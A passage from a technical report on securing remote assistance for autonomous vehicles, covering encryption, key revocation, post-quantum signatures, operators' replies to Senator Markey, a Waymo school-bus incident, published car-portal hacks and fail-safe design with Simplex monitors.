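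Moving between cells adds far more delay than encryption does. Fezeu and colleagues found that needless switching back and forth between cells, which could happen within 15 seconds as the vehicle turned, raised the delay of sensor frames by up to 85%. Going from a good signal to a poor one raised it by about 48%. The TLS connection usually survives a change of cell because the vehicle keeps its IP address. A change of carrier gives the vehicle a new address, so an ordinary TLS connection breaks and the vehicle has to reconnect.

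TLS has two shortcuts for reconnecting. The vehicle can reuse a secret from the last connection, which avoids sending certificates but still takes a round trip. It can also send data immediately, in 0-RTT mode, but TLS then can't guarantee that nobody will replay that data on another connection. An attacker could resend a vehicle's old request for help and have an assistant answer a question about a scene that no longer exists. Operators should not use 0-RTT for anything that affects driving.

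A second modem on another carrier avoids the problem better, because a vehicle that keeps a TLS connection open on both modems can switch between them without a handshake. The Minneapolis team proposed using several carriers to reduce the worst delays, so the second modem would help with that too.

TLS over TCP is a poor choice for live video because one lost packet delays everything after it. WebRTC instead protects each video packet separately, so the receiver can skip a missing one and decrypt the next.

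### Cancelling keys across a fleet

An operator must be able to cancel a certificate before it expires, known as revoking it, whenever a key leaks, an assistant leaves or a vehicle is scrapped. Revoking a vehicle's certificate is fairly easy because the backend is always online and can keep a list of cancelled certificates to refuse. But TLS normally checks a certificate only during the handshake, so the operator must also close any open connection. It must also delete the saved secrets for reconnecting, or the vehicle could reconnect without showing a certificate.

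Revoking the backend's certificate is harder because the vehicles have to check whether it has been revoked. A robotaxi that has just left an underground garage can't safely download a list of revoked certificates over a connection it hasn't yet authenticated. The backend can instead attach a recent statement, signed by the certificate authority, that its certificate is still valid. The vehicle has to reject any connection that lacks this statement, since an attacker with the backend's stolen key would leave it out.

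Short-lived certificates need less infrastructure. If the backend's certificate lasts 24 hours, a stolen key is useful for a day at most, even if nobody notices the theft. However, an outage at the certificate authority could disconnect the whole fleet within a day. Renewing every 12 hours leaves at least half a day for repairs. A vehicle's own certificate may expire during months in storage, so the depot needs a secure way to issue a new one.

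An assistant's certificate could last one shift. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, so a key stolen from a desk after a shift would be useless because its certificate would have expired. The vehicles would need to store only the authority's public key. By contrast, Tesla's app system stores each app's key in each car, and automatic pairing for business customers works only on cars with fewer than 20 keys. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, so storing all their keys in every car would be clumsy, and removing one person would mean updating about 3,000 vehicles.

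During a long-lived connection, TLS can replace a session key without a new handshake, but it derives the new key from the old one, so an attacker who has stolen the old key can calculate the next. A new handshake shuts the attacker out unless they also hold one of the certificate keys. For a robotaxi that stays connected all day, a new handshake every hour or so adds almost no overhead.

### Moving to post-quantum algorithms

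A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that vehicles use today, and newer algorithms are designed to withstand one. The key exchange is the more urgent part to replace, because an attacker can record encrypted video and trip data now and decrypt them later. Forward secrecy wouldn't help, since the quantum computer could compute the discarded private keys from the public keys in the recording. Operators can often fix this with a software update. Major browsers already combine an elliptic-curve key exchange with a post-quantum one called ML-KEM, which adds about 2.3 kilobytes to a handshake.

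Signatures are less urgent, because forging a command requires a working quantum computer at the time of the attack. They are also harder to replace, because the new ones are much larger:

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256, in wide use today | 64 | 64 |
| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |

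A 2,420-byte signature is trivial for an occasional "resume driving" message but not for remote driving. A system that sends 100 commands a second and signs each with ML-DSA-44 would need 1.9 megabits per second for signatures alone, over six times the 0.3 megabits per second that Fezeu and colleagues give for the whole command stream. Each signature would also need two packets, and losing either packet would lose the command. A designer could instead sign once to open the session and protect each steering command with a short MAC, which is far less vulnerable to quantum computers.

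The handshake grows as well. If each side sends two certificates, one for itself and one for an intermediate authority, the keys and signatures take up about 320 bytes per side with today's elliptic curves and 9,900 with ML-DSA-44. TCP usually sends about 14,600 bytes before waiting for a reply, so the ML-DSA-44 version fits. With ML-DSA-65, the backend's side comes to about 15,000 bytes including the new key share, so the handshake would need another round trip, which takes about 37 milliseconds in Minneapolis.

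Signature size is more of a problem inside the vehicle. If the computer that holds the vehicle still is on a CAN FD bus, a P-256 signature fits in one message, but an ML-DSA-44 signature needs at least 38. The delay from sending the extra messages is tolerable for a stopped car, but the software has to reassemble the signature safely.

In 2024 NIST proposed disallowing today's elliptic-curve methods for US government use after 2035. A truck built this year could still be on the road then, though a robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day may well wear out first. The change also has to reach every part that checks a signature. Tesla tells developers that its cars accept only P-256 keys for signed commands, so a different type of key would require new vehicle software. Older vehicles may never get it. According to the PyPI page for *TeslaPy*, an unofficial Tesla control program, Model S and X cars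 from before 2021 don't support the signed-command protocol and still accept commands through the older interface.

During the changeover, vehicles may need to accept both old and new signatures. A vehicle that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker of the two, so the operator has to switch off the old method as soon as every legitimate sender uses the new one. The root of trust needs the most foresight because no update can change its permanent start-up program, so manufacturers should choose chips now that can check post-quantum signatures.

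### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey's February letter also asked the seven companies which encryption protocols protected the link to their remote assistants and how those assistants logged in. The answers, dated between 17 February and 26 March, varied widely in detail.

| Company | Encryption of the link | Operator login |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Mutual TLS with certificates; blocks expired and unauthorised commands | Multi-factor, with a log of login attempts |
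| Waymo | Encrypted and mutually authenticated; protocol not named | Multi-factor with hardware, on company-managed devices |
| Tesla | Encrypted, authenticated channels for video, audio, telemetry and commands; protocol not named | Multi-factor with hardware before any vehicle connection |
| Zoox | Encrypted, over a private wireless network for authorised devices | Multi-factor, for approved people only |
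| Motional | "Encrypted in depth"; no protocol named | "Modern authentication practices" |
| Nuro | Encryption in line with federal guidelines; no protocol named | "Strong authentication" |
| Aurora | No details | No details |

May Mobility gave the most useful answer about the link. It rejects expired commands, which addresses the delayed-message attack that TLS doesn't stop. It said it requires mutual TLS for "client-to-vehicle interactions", which could mean that an assistant's own computer authenticates to the vehicle or only that a server does. Waymo and Tesla were more specific about login. Their hardware-based methods should resist phishing better than codes sent by text message, which also count as multi-factor authentication.

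Nuro argued that public details could create vulnerabilities, and Interiano offered the senator's office a private briefing on Aurora's security. Nuro's argument is a fair reason to withhold network diagrams or the location of keys, but a weak reason to withhold the name of a protocol, because the design of TLS is public and its security depends on keeping the keys secret.

None of the seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey whether assistants sign commands at their origin, how quickly a stolen key stops working or when they will adopt post-quantum algorithms. Without the first answer, an outsider can't tell whether an intruder in the backend could create valid commands. None of the five findings in his office's report concerns encryption, although one raises general cybersecurity concerns about Waymo's overseas assistants.

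### What encryption can't stop

Encryption does not prevent jamming, and it stops protecting a message once the message reaches an endpoint. Malware on an assistant's workstation can wait until the assistant logs in, then show "stay stopped" on the screen while sending "resume" to the hardware key for signing. This is harder if the key has its own small display on which the assistant confirms the command. A breach of a company's web portal can have a similar effect, since the portal's server may send valid commands for an intruder.

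Encryption and authentication do not stop a malicious insider who has a valid account, a valid key and permission to use them. Signatures help afterwards by showing whose key approved the command, and requiring a second approval means the insider needs an accomplice. Honest mistakes also get through, because a secure link delivers incorrect information intact. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

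Encrypted traffic also reveals information through its size and timing. Rescorla warns that TLS doesn't hide the length of messages unless the application adds padding, and has no specific defence against traffic analysis. If a vehicle uploads video only when it needs help, someone watching the network can tell that it is stuck without decrypting anything. If "resume" is always shorter than "stay stopped", they can also tell which command was sent. Padding every command to the same length prevents this and adds a few hundred bytes. Hiding when the vehicle needs help would require uploading video continuously, at about 3.6 gigabytes an hour for a single camera, so most operators would probably accept that leak.

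## Limiting what a remote person or server can make the vehicle do

A command can pass every check on its signature, age and sender and still be mistaken or malicious, so the vehicle also needs to limit what any message can make it do. This follows the principle of least authority, which gives each person, program and server only the powers its job requires.

A limit on remote commands, such as a speed cap, has to be enforced by the computer in the vehicle that controls the wheels, so that it applies to every sender. If the cap exists only in the remote assistant's software, an intruder can bypass it by sending commands from another program. To remove a cap in the vehicle, an attacker would have to alter the vehicle's software, which secure boot and signed updates make much harder.

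### From yes-or-no answers to remote driving

Remote inputs differ in how much of the decision they leave to the ADS.

| Input | Example | What the ADS still decides | What a bad input could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Saying whether a bus has its stop signals on | Whether, when and how to move | Driving on a false belief about the scene |
| Path suggestion | Two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area | Whether the path is safe, and how to follow it | A move into a place the ADS would otherwise avoid |
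| Nudge | A short move forwards or backwards | Depends on the design | A low-speed collision with something the sensors missed |
| Remote driving | Steering, braking and accelerating | Little, apart from enforcing limits | A collision at any speed up to the cap |

The lane changes are an example from Motional's letter to Markey, in which the company wrote that its ADS checks the surroundings as it carries out a suggestion and won't proceed if an object is in the path. May Mobility's assistants can approve moves that take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", although the ADS may still reject, adjust or delay them. Such an approval lets the vehicle do something it wouldn't do alone, so a stolen account is dangerous even if it can only approve moves.

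Some commands affect safety even though they don't steer or move the vehicle. Tesla's assistants can lock and unlock doors, change the destination and reboot systems. Rebooting the driving computer at speed could be more dangerous than any nudge, and unlocking the doors could expose a passenger to someone outside. Tesla wrote that it may restrict some functions depending on the vehicle's situation, which is the right approach. For example, a vehicle could block reboots of its driving computer unless it is parked.

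### The speed caps reported in 2026

According to a letter from Tesla, a remote assistant can take control of the car only at or below 2 mph, and only after every other option has failed. The assistant can then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct input starts only from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. The car also limits acceleration and checks the connection and its own systems before it accepts a command.

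Waymo has a narrower tool for a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained assistant in the United States can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Suppose a child steps in front of the car, the remote assistant takes a second to react, and the video and the command together add half a second of delay. At the 10 mph cap, the car travels 6.7 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 1.3 metres at the 2 mph cap. It also has 25 times as much kinetic energy at 10 mph. A car under remote control at that speed therefore needs to brake for obstacles by itself. Tesla didn't mention automatic braking among its examples of limits on remote control, but it didn't present them as a complete list.

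Aurora's trucks have no remote control function. Interiano concluded that neither staff nor outsiders can remotely control a truck on the road. This holds for the assistance channel, which gives an intruder no remote control function to misuse. An attacker who got malicious software into a signed update might still be able to control a truck, but that attack is much harder. The drawback of having no remote control is that if a truck stops in a bad place and remote advice doesn't resolve the problem, somebody has to go and move it.

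I think a 2 mph tool that works only on a stopped vehicle is defensible, because a car stranded in a motorway lane is in danger for as long as it stays there. The case for 10 mph is weaker, because the extra speed would mainly save time on longer moves, and a recovery crew could handle most of those.

### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

At 65 mph, a vehicle covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 7 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. The table shows how far a vehicle travels at that speed during the longest one-way delay that each company reported to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

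| Company | One-way delay reported (milliseconds) | Travel at 65 mph during the longest delay (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140; worst case 500 | 14.5 |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | 9.7 |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | 8.7 |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | 7.3 |
| Nuro | 200 | 5.8 |
| Aurora, Tesla | None given | – |

The figures can't be used to rank the companies, because some companies gave a worst case and others only a typical value. May Mobility looks worst in the last column partly because it disclosed more. Tesla's lack of disclosure matters most, because it is the only one of the seven that described letting assistants drive its vehicles remotely. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that set a comparable threshold for remote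 assistance.

Delay matters less for advice to a stopped vehicle because the vehicle isn't moving while it waits, but the scene can still change. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second moves only 35 centimetres during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, but 7 metres in the five seconds an assistant might take to look at the picture and answer. Most of the risk therefore comes from the assistant's response time, and a faster network would barely reduce it. The ADS has to check the scene again just before the vehicle moves.

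In the dispute over its overseas centres, Waymo argued that network routes matter more than physical distance, noting that its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replied that the overseas delay is still two-thirds higher. Both are correct. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal if the remote assistants were steering, but it makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds.

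### A wrong answer about a school bus

Every company told Markey that its ADS would reject dangerous advice. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a case that tests this claim. A school bus stopped to pick up pupils in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

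The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off, and nobody crashed. NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March.

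Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo accepts foreign licences for its overseas staff. The car and the bus were both standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made little difference.

The more basic problem is that the ADS requested help because it couldn't determine whether the bus was loading children, so it couldn't reliably recognise a wrong answer. A check for obstacles wouldn't have helped either, since the lane ahead may well have been clear. The law requires drivers to stop because a child might run into that lane a moment later. The companies' assurance is therefore more convincing for hazards that the sensors can detect directly, such as a cyclist in the suggested path, than for facts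 about the scene that the vehicle has asked a person to supply.

Waymo's software itself also had trouble with school buses. In December 2025, the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they might pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix in November. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents happened after the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

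These totals don't show how often an assistant gave bad advice, and NTSB has described a wrong answer only in the January incident. They do suggest that the onboard software was a poor safeguard against an assistant's mistake about a school bus, because it made similar mistakes itself. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that investigators had added an incident from 25 March to the case. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, which is encouraging, although some violations may not have led to citations.

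A safer design would require more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes". One assistant's "yes" would be enough, because it keeps the car stopped. A "no" lets the car pass a bus that may be loading children, so the car could require a second assistant to agree, or wait until its own cameras no longer detect red lights or a stop arm. This would sometimes leave a robotaxi waiting beside an empty parked bus. It would also mean that an intruder with one stolen account could keep the car waiting but couldn't send it past the bus.

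### When advice amounts to a driving decision

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, argues that someone can be driving without a steering wheel. He thinks the test should be whether a remote assistant's decision can harm other road users. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he lists things an assistant may have to decide, such as what a traffic signal shows, whether an object is a person, and whether a car can safely move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian.

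Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, describes driving and assisting as a spectrum, and says that for current systems any assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. His main example is from January 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi entered a junction on a red light after a remote assistant gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. If a person in the car had made the same decision, most people would call that person the driver.

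The companies reply that the ADS performs the whole driving task and decides whether to use the advice. Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which its car waits to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. It also cited a 2025 audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which examined whether the work of Waymo's assistants met the industry definition of remote assistance and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guidelines. The audit is useful evidence that the assistants don't steer the cars. But the guidelines come from a consortium of autonomous vehicle companies, so following them doesn't answer Koopman's objection to where they set the limits of remote assistance.

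A reader who commented on Koopman's article suggested letting a remote assistant override ordinary driving rules but never the vehicle's basic collision avoidance. This would have stopped the car if a child had already been in front of it, but it wouldn't have prevented the illegal pass in Austin. Rules about school buses and red lights also need protection from remote override, because they are meant to keep the vehicle out of situations where emergency braking might come too late.

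Koopman's test is better for cybersecurity because an intruder can misuse a button even if the company calls it "advice". Designers should therefore classify each input by the worst thing it can cause. The companies are right that onboard control removes a large class of attacks, particularly those that need split-second steering, but an attacker can still give the vehicle false information.

Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible if its system accepts bad advice from a remote assistant. He opposes putting the blame mainly on assistants, who could then be faulted for a system's bad design. Holding manufacturers responsible would also give them a reason to build better limits, since they couldn't pass the cost of a crash to a contractor's employee.

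California's new rules keep the distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants but regulate both. California DMV's *Express Terms* counts anyone who performs even part of the driving task in real time as a remote driver. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department aligned both definitions with SAE's after industry comments. Remote assistants need training and certification for each type of request they handle. Waymo's shoulder tool comes close to remote driving, because a person who chooses a steering angle and tells the car to creep forward arguably performs part of the driving task.

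### Web portals that gave strangers access to cars

In June 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found that they could control functions of a Kia using only its licence plate. Curry reports in *Hacking Kia* that the method took about 30 seconds and worked even without an active subscription to Kia's online service. It also exposed the owner's name, phone number, email and home address, and let an attacker add themselves as a second user of the car without the owner noticing.

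SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers* reports that the researchers could track a car, unlock it, start the engine, sound the horn, flash the headlights and view its cameras. The flaw was in authorisation. Kia's system let an outsider register as a dealer and then become the registered owner of someone else's car, according to Hackaday's *Hacking Kia Remotely Hijack a Car Using Only Its License Plate* (2024). The system should have checked that the account belonged to a real dealer and that the current owner had agreed to the change. Kia fixed the flaw before the researcher Sam Curry published it, and there was no known misuse.

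Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes how he and Shubham Shah used an employee portal in November 2024 to gain access to customer accounts and connected vehicles across the United States, Canada and Japan. They could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate a car, and retrieve a year of its location history, accurate to within 5 metres.

The portal let someone reset an employee's password without confirming that the employee had requested it, according to Security Affairs' *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars*. The second login step ran only in the user's browser, according to Auto Connected Car's *Hack in Mom's Subaru Starlink 4 Remote Control, Location, Personal Data* (2025), so the server never enforced it. Subaru fixed the flaws within 24 hours of receiving the report.

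In both attacks, the researchers sent commands through the company's own systems, which already had permission to send them, so they didn't need to break the encryption between the servers and the cars. Better passwords wouldn't have been enough without a permission check on every request. The employee account in the Subaru case was also far too powerful, because few jobs require access to every car in three countries.

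The published lists of functions don't include steering or braking, so these flaws threatened privacy and property more than they risked crashes. The same mistake in a robotaxi company's portal could be worse, because its servers also send routes and driving advice. The vehicle can limit the damage by accepting driving advice only in reply to a request it has recently sent. Waymo's assistants already work this way, as its ADS starts each request. An intruder would then have to wait for a car to get stuck and couldn't target vehicles at will.

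Operators should also ensure that the people who use permissions can't grant them. Waymo wrote that its assistants can't access the systems that enforce their certifications. A thief with an assistant's login therefore shouldn't be able to raise the account's level.

### Commands that reach the whole fleet

Some commands have to reach many vehicles quickly, such as when a fire crew needs every robotaxi to leave several blocks. Phoning each company about each car would take too long. California's rules, approved on 28 April 2026, let local emergency officials send operators a geofencing message that marks out an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says autonomous vehicles inside the area must leave and no others may enter, and that violations can lead to restrictions on a company's permit.

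The manufacturer has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the vehicles may take longer to get out. The California DMV adopted the "issue direction" wording in its definition of the area after commenters said that its draft went beyond the state law. This wording is also safer, since a car shouldn't speed past a fire hose to meet a deadline.

The same channel is an attractive target because a forged message could empty a district of robotaxis, strand people who need a ride, or push hundreds of cars onto the same few roads. The rules' definition of emergency officials includes dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and medical crews, so the operator can't manage all the accounts itself. When an agency tells a manufacturer that it wants to use the system, the manufacturer has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. That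 would be a good time to exchange cryptographic keys and agree on which area the agency may close.

Each closure message also includes a duration, which the official can extend. An earlier draft would have kept the area closed until the agency reopened it. Closures now end by themselves, which limits the damage from a forged message.

The operator could obey a message closing a few blocks immediately and phone the agency afterwards to confirm it. A message closing half a city could require a second official's approval within the two minutes. In both cases, the message should change only where the vehicles may go. The ADS still chooses the route and obeys traffic law, so even a forged message can't make a car drive through a crowd.

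Two-person approval suits other rare and powerful commands, such as stopping the whole fleet or changing a speed limit across a city. The second person must be able to see why the first wants to send the command. Someone who approves fifty requests a day with one click adds little protection. Waiting for a second person is acceptable for a planned change, but one person should be able to immediately stop a single car that is about to enter a flooded road.

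If a rate limit lets each account release four stopped vehicles a minute, a thief with one stolen account would need more than twelve hours to release a fleet of 3,000, assuming all of them were waiting for release. But an intruder in the backend might control all 70 assistants' accounts and release the whole fleet in about 11 minutes. The operator therefore also needs a limit on total releases, enforced by a system that the backend's ordinary administrators can't change. A strict limit would slow down honest staff when hundreds of vehicles need help at once, so a supervisor with separate credentials should be able to raise it briefly.

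Operators can use staged delivery to send commands to vehicles gradually, as Waymo does with new software. An operator could send a new routing rule to 30 cars, wait ten minutes, then send it to 300 and finally to the rest. If the first cars brake hard or stop in odd places, delivery halts automatically. An attacker could evade this safeguard with a command that does nothing until the following morning, when every car already has it. Vehicles should reject delayed commands unless the operator has a specific need for them, and test any they accept as if the start time had already arrived.

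There isn't time to try an emergency message on 30 cars first, but the operator can send it in order of distance. Vehicles inside the closed area get it first, then those heading towards it, all within the two minutes. A car on the other side of the city only needs a list of streets to avoid, so a forged closure would barely affect its trip.

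## Detecting trouble and bringing the vehicle to a safe state

Limits on remote commands reduce the harm an intruder can do, but a vehicle must also cope when a fault or an attack makes one of its parts fail. Suppose a driverless truck is travelling at 65 mph in the middle lane of a motorway when its main driving computer stops responding. Nobody is in the cab, and a remote person couldn't take over in time. Koopman estimates that someone who joins when things are already going wrong might need 45 seconds to a minute to understand the situation. In 45 seconds the truck travels 1.3 kilometres.

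The truck therefore has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal in any objective sense. A truck stopped in the middle lane at night can meet the definition, as can one parked in a service area. The new UN rules have the same gap.

### From the first alarm to the end of the stop

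In a typical design, the driving computer sends the brake controller a short authenticated message, called a heartbeat, perhaps every 10 milliseconds. The sequence starts when five in a row fail to arrive and the brake controller alerts a backup computer. By then, the truck has travelled about 1.5 metres since the last heartbeat.

The backup then checks whether it can rely on the sensors, steering and brakes, since these determine which manoeuvres are possible. It doesn't have to determine whether a fault or an attack made the main computer stop responding, because it would drive the same way for the next few seconds in either case.

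| Manoeuvre | When it suits | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability | One of several overlapping sensors has failed | Nearly everything, at a lower speed | Another failure before the trip ends |
| Leave the road | The main computer has failed but the backup can see and steer | Steering, brakes, power and some sensors | A collision while changing lanes |
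| Stop in lane | The vehicle can't steer, or can't see well enough to change lanes | Brakes, and steering if the road bends | A crash from behind, or a blocked ambulance |

The truck's backup chooses to stop on the hard shoulder. If it needs five seconds to find a gap and then brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, the manoeuvre takes about 20 seconds and 355 metres. During that time it has to keep checking that the shoulder is clear, because a broken-down car may already be there. The main computer can continually calculate a path to a safe stop and store it in the backup in advance. But the path is soon out of date, and an attacker who has compromised the main computer could have stored a bad one, so the backup must check it with its own sensors.

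Recovery begins once the truck has stopped. Restarting the main computer may clear a fault, but an attacker's changes to its software may remain. The truck should save its logs and stay where it is until it receives a signed release, even if the restarted computer reports no problems.

### When a vehicle must keep working after a failure

A fail-safe design is enough if the vehicle can stop almost at once. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second can cut its motor, apply a brake and stop within 40 centimetres. Heavy trucks also have fail-safe parking brakes, which are applied by springs and held off by air pressure, so a loss of air applies them.

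A vehicle braking from a motorway speed of 65 mph at 4 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds and 106 metres to stop. If it can't steer during that time on a gentle curve with a radius of one kilometre, it ends up about 5.6 metres off course, which is more than the width of a lane. Its steering therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure.

The same is true of its brakes, power and computing. Designers usually provide two steering motors with separate electronics, two ways to build up brake pressure, and two power supplies arranged so a short circuit in one can't drain the other. The second computer can be much simpler than the first, because it only has to drive for a minute or two. Waymo mentioned redundant computing, sensors and software in its letter to Markey. None of the other six companies described duplicate onboard hardware, although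 the senator hadn't asked about it.

### How much a second channel helps

In the earlier example, two computers that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour if their failures are independent. Now suppose that 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as a flooded compartment or a bug in shared code:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

The pair now fails about 100 times as often. In a fleet that drives 200,000 hours a week, both computers would fail together once every five weeks instead of once in nearly ten years. Adding a third identical computer would barely help, because a shared cause would disable it too. The 1% is an assumption, at the low end of the 1% to 10% that engineers in other industries commonly assume.

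The calculation also assumes that the vehicle detects a broken backup immediately. If it tests the backup only once every 16 hours of driving, a failure will go undetected for eight hours on average. The rate of double failures from independent causes then rises from 10⁻⁸ to about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Frequent self-tests are an easy way to shorten this delay, but they don't prevent a shared cause from disabling both the main system and its backup.

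An attacker who knows a flaw shared by both computers can disable them together, however rarely they fail by chance. The main defence is diversity, which means giving the two computers different chips, operating systems, code and keys. An attacker then needs to find a separate flaw in each and exploit both at the same time.

Diversity means the manufacturer has to maintain and patch two sets of software, and programmers who work separately still make some of the same mistakes. It also gives an attacker more ways to make one channel fail, which may be enough to force a stop. Diversity is still worthwhile for a vehicle at speed, because a controlled stop is far less dangerous than losing both channels.

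### A simple controller that can take over

A working backup can't help if it takes over too late. The Simplex pattern, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, addresses this problem. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the normal driving but isn't guaranteed to be safe, a simple safe controller that handles dangerous situations, and a monitor that decides which one is in charge. Engineers can often prove that a simple braking program will stop the vehicle under stated conditions, while they can't prove much about a large neural network.

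The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. For a stationary obstacle ahead, it can leave the normal controller in charge as long as:

gap > v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time needed to switch, and a is the braking rate that the safe controller can guarantee. At 50 km/h, with a switching time of 0.2 seconds and guaranteed braking of 6 metres per second squared, the monitor must act before the gap falls to 19 metres. If the controller can guarantee only 3 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, the monitor must act before the gap falls to 35 metres.

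A safe controller with a weak guarantee interrupts normal driving more often. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem by preparing several safe controllers for a mobile robot and choosing among them according to the situation. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

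Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured the effect of needless braking in a driving simulator. To make a neural network ignore a parked obstacle, they replayed the commands it had given on an empty road. Without protection, the car hit an obstacle in its own lane in all ten runs. An earlier Simplex design, with a lidar program that provably detects obstacles above a certain size, avoided a collision every time. But when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car with this design braked to a halt so often that it finished only one run in ten.

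The new design lets the safety program use the neural network's estimate of lane positions. For an obstacle in the next lane, the program releases the throttle without braking, and the car finished seven in ten runs without a collision. In a separate simulator, the safety program reported the missed obstacle to the planner and requested a new path. The car got past the obstacle without an emergency stop in 29 of 39 runs.

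The lane information is a worry for security. Bansal and colleagues prove that the design keeps its guarantee if obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. They also give a formula for when both fail:

chance of an unsafe action = f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

In this formula, f₁ is the chance that a lane error alone causes an unsafe action, f₂ is the chance that an unprotected missed obstacle causes one, and f₃ is the chance that the lane error also misleads the safety program. If f₁ is 0.1 and f₂ is 0.9, the earlier design has a risk of 0.1. The new one has a risk of 0.26 if f₃ is 0.2, and 0.91 if f₃ is 1, the same as with no safety program. Random faults may rarely affect both functions, but both outputs came from the same neural network in the simulator tests, and an attacker who controlled it could falsify them together. A vehicle designed against attack should get its lane data from another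 source or accept the extra braking.

A Simplex monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can return control once the system is safe and stable. That works if the main controller made a mistake in an unusual situation. But a compromised controller could behave normally until it regains control, so after signs of tampering, the safe controller should keep control until the trip ends.

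### Signs that something is wrong

A monitor that measures the gap ahead detects trouble only when the vehicle is already close to danger. Other signs can appear earlier, but most of them also have harmless causes.

| Trigger | Possible attack | Innocent cause | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages fail authentication | A forger on the onboard network | Wrong key after a repair | Discard them; stop by a separate channel if they continue |
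| Heartbeat missing | Someone has disabled a computer | A crash or loose connector | Switch to the backup and leave the road |
| Software has changed | Malware or an altered AI model | A damaged memory chip | Run a verified copy and end the trip soon |
| Sensors disagree | A blinded or deceived sensor | Glare, dirt or heavy rain | Slow down and rely on the others |

Intrusion detection means watching for such signs automatically. In one of their QCar experiments, Tsai and colleagues shone a laser into the small vehicle's depth camera and recorded exactly when the laser was on. They then trained seven machine-learning methods to tell normal driving from driving under attack, using 88,976 samples split almost equally between the two.

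The best method, a random forest, caught 89.4% of the attack samples, and 80.1% of its alarms were correct. In a later test of where to set the alarm threshold, it missed none of 13,902 attack samples and raised false alarms on 155 of 3,893 normal ones, or 4%. These results are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the method misses about one attack sample in ten. The later test also contained far more attack samples than normal ones, so the 89.4% figure is safer to rely on.

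The other experiment changed the configuration of the car's object-recognition software while the car was driving. The QCar calculated a cryptographic fingerprint of the AI model and its settings and compared it with a trusted value. It detected every change at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres a second, with checks every one, three or five seconds. In one timed run, it detected the change after 0.03 seconds and restored the trusted files 0.002 seconds later. In another run, the car switched to its backup software after the attack and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later.

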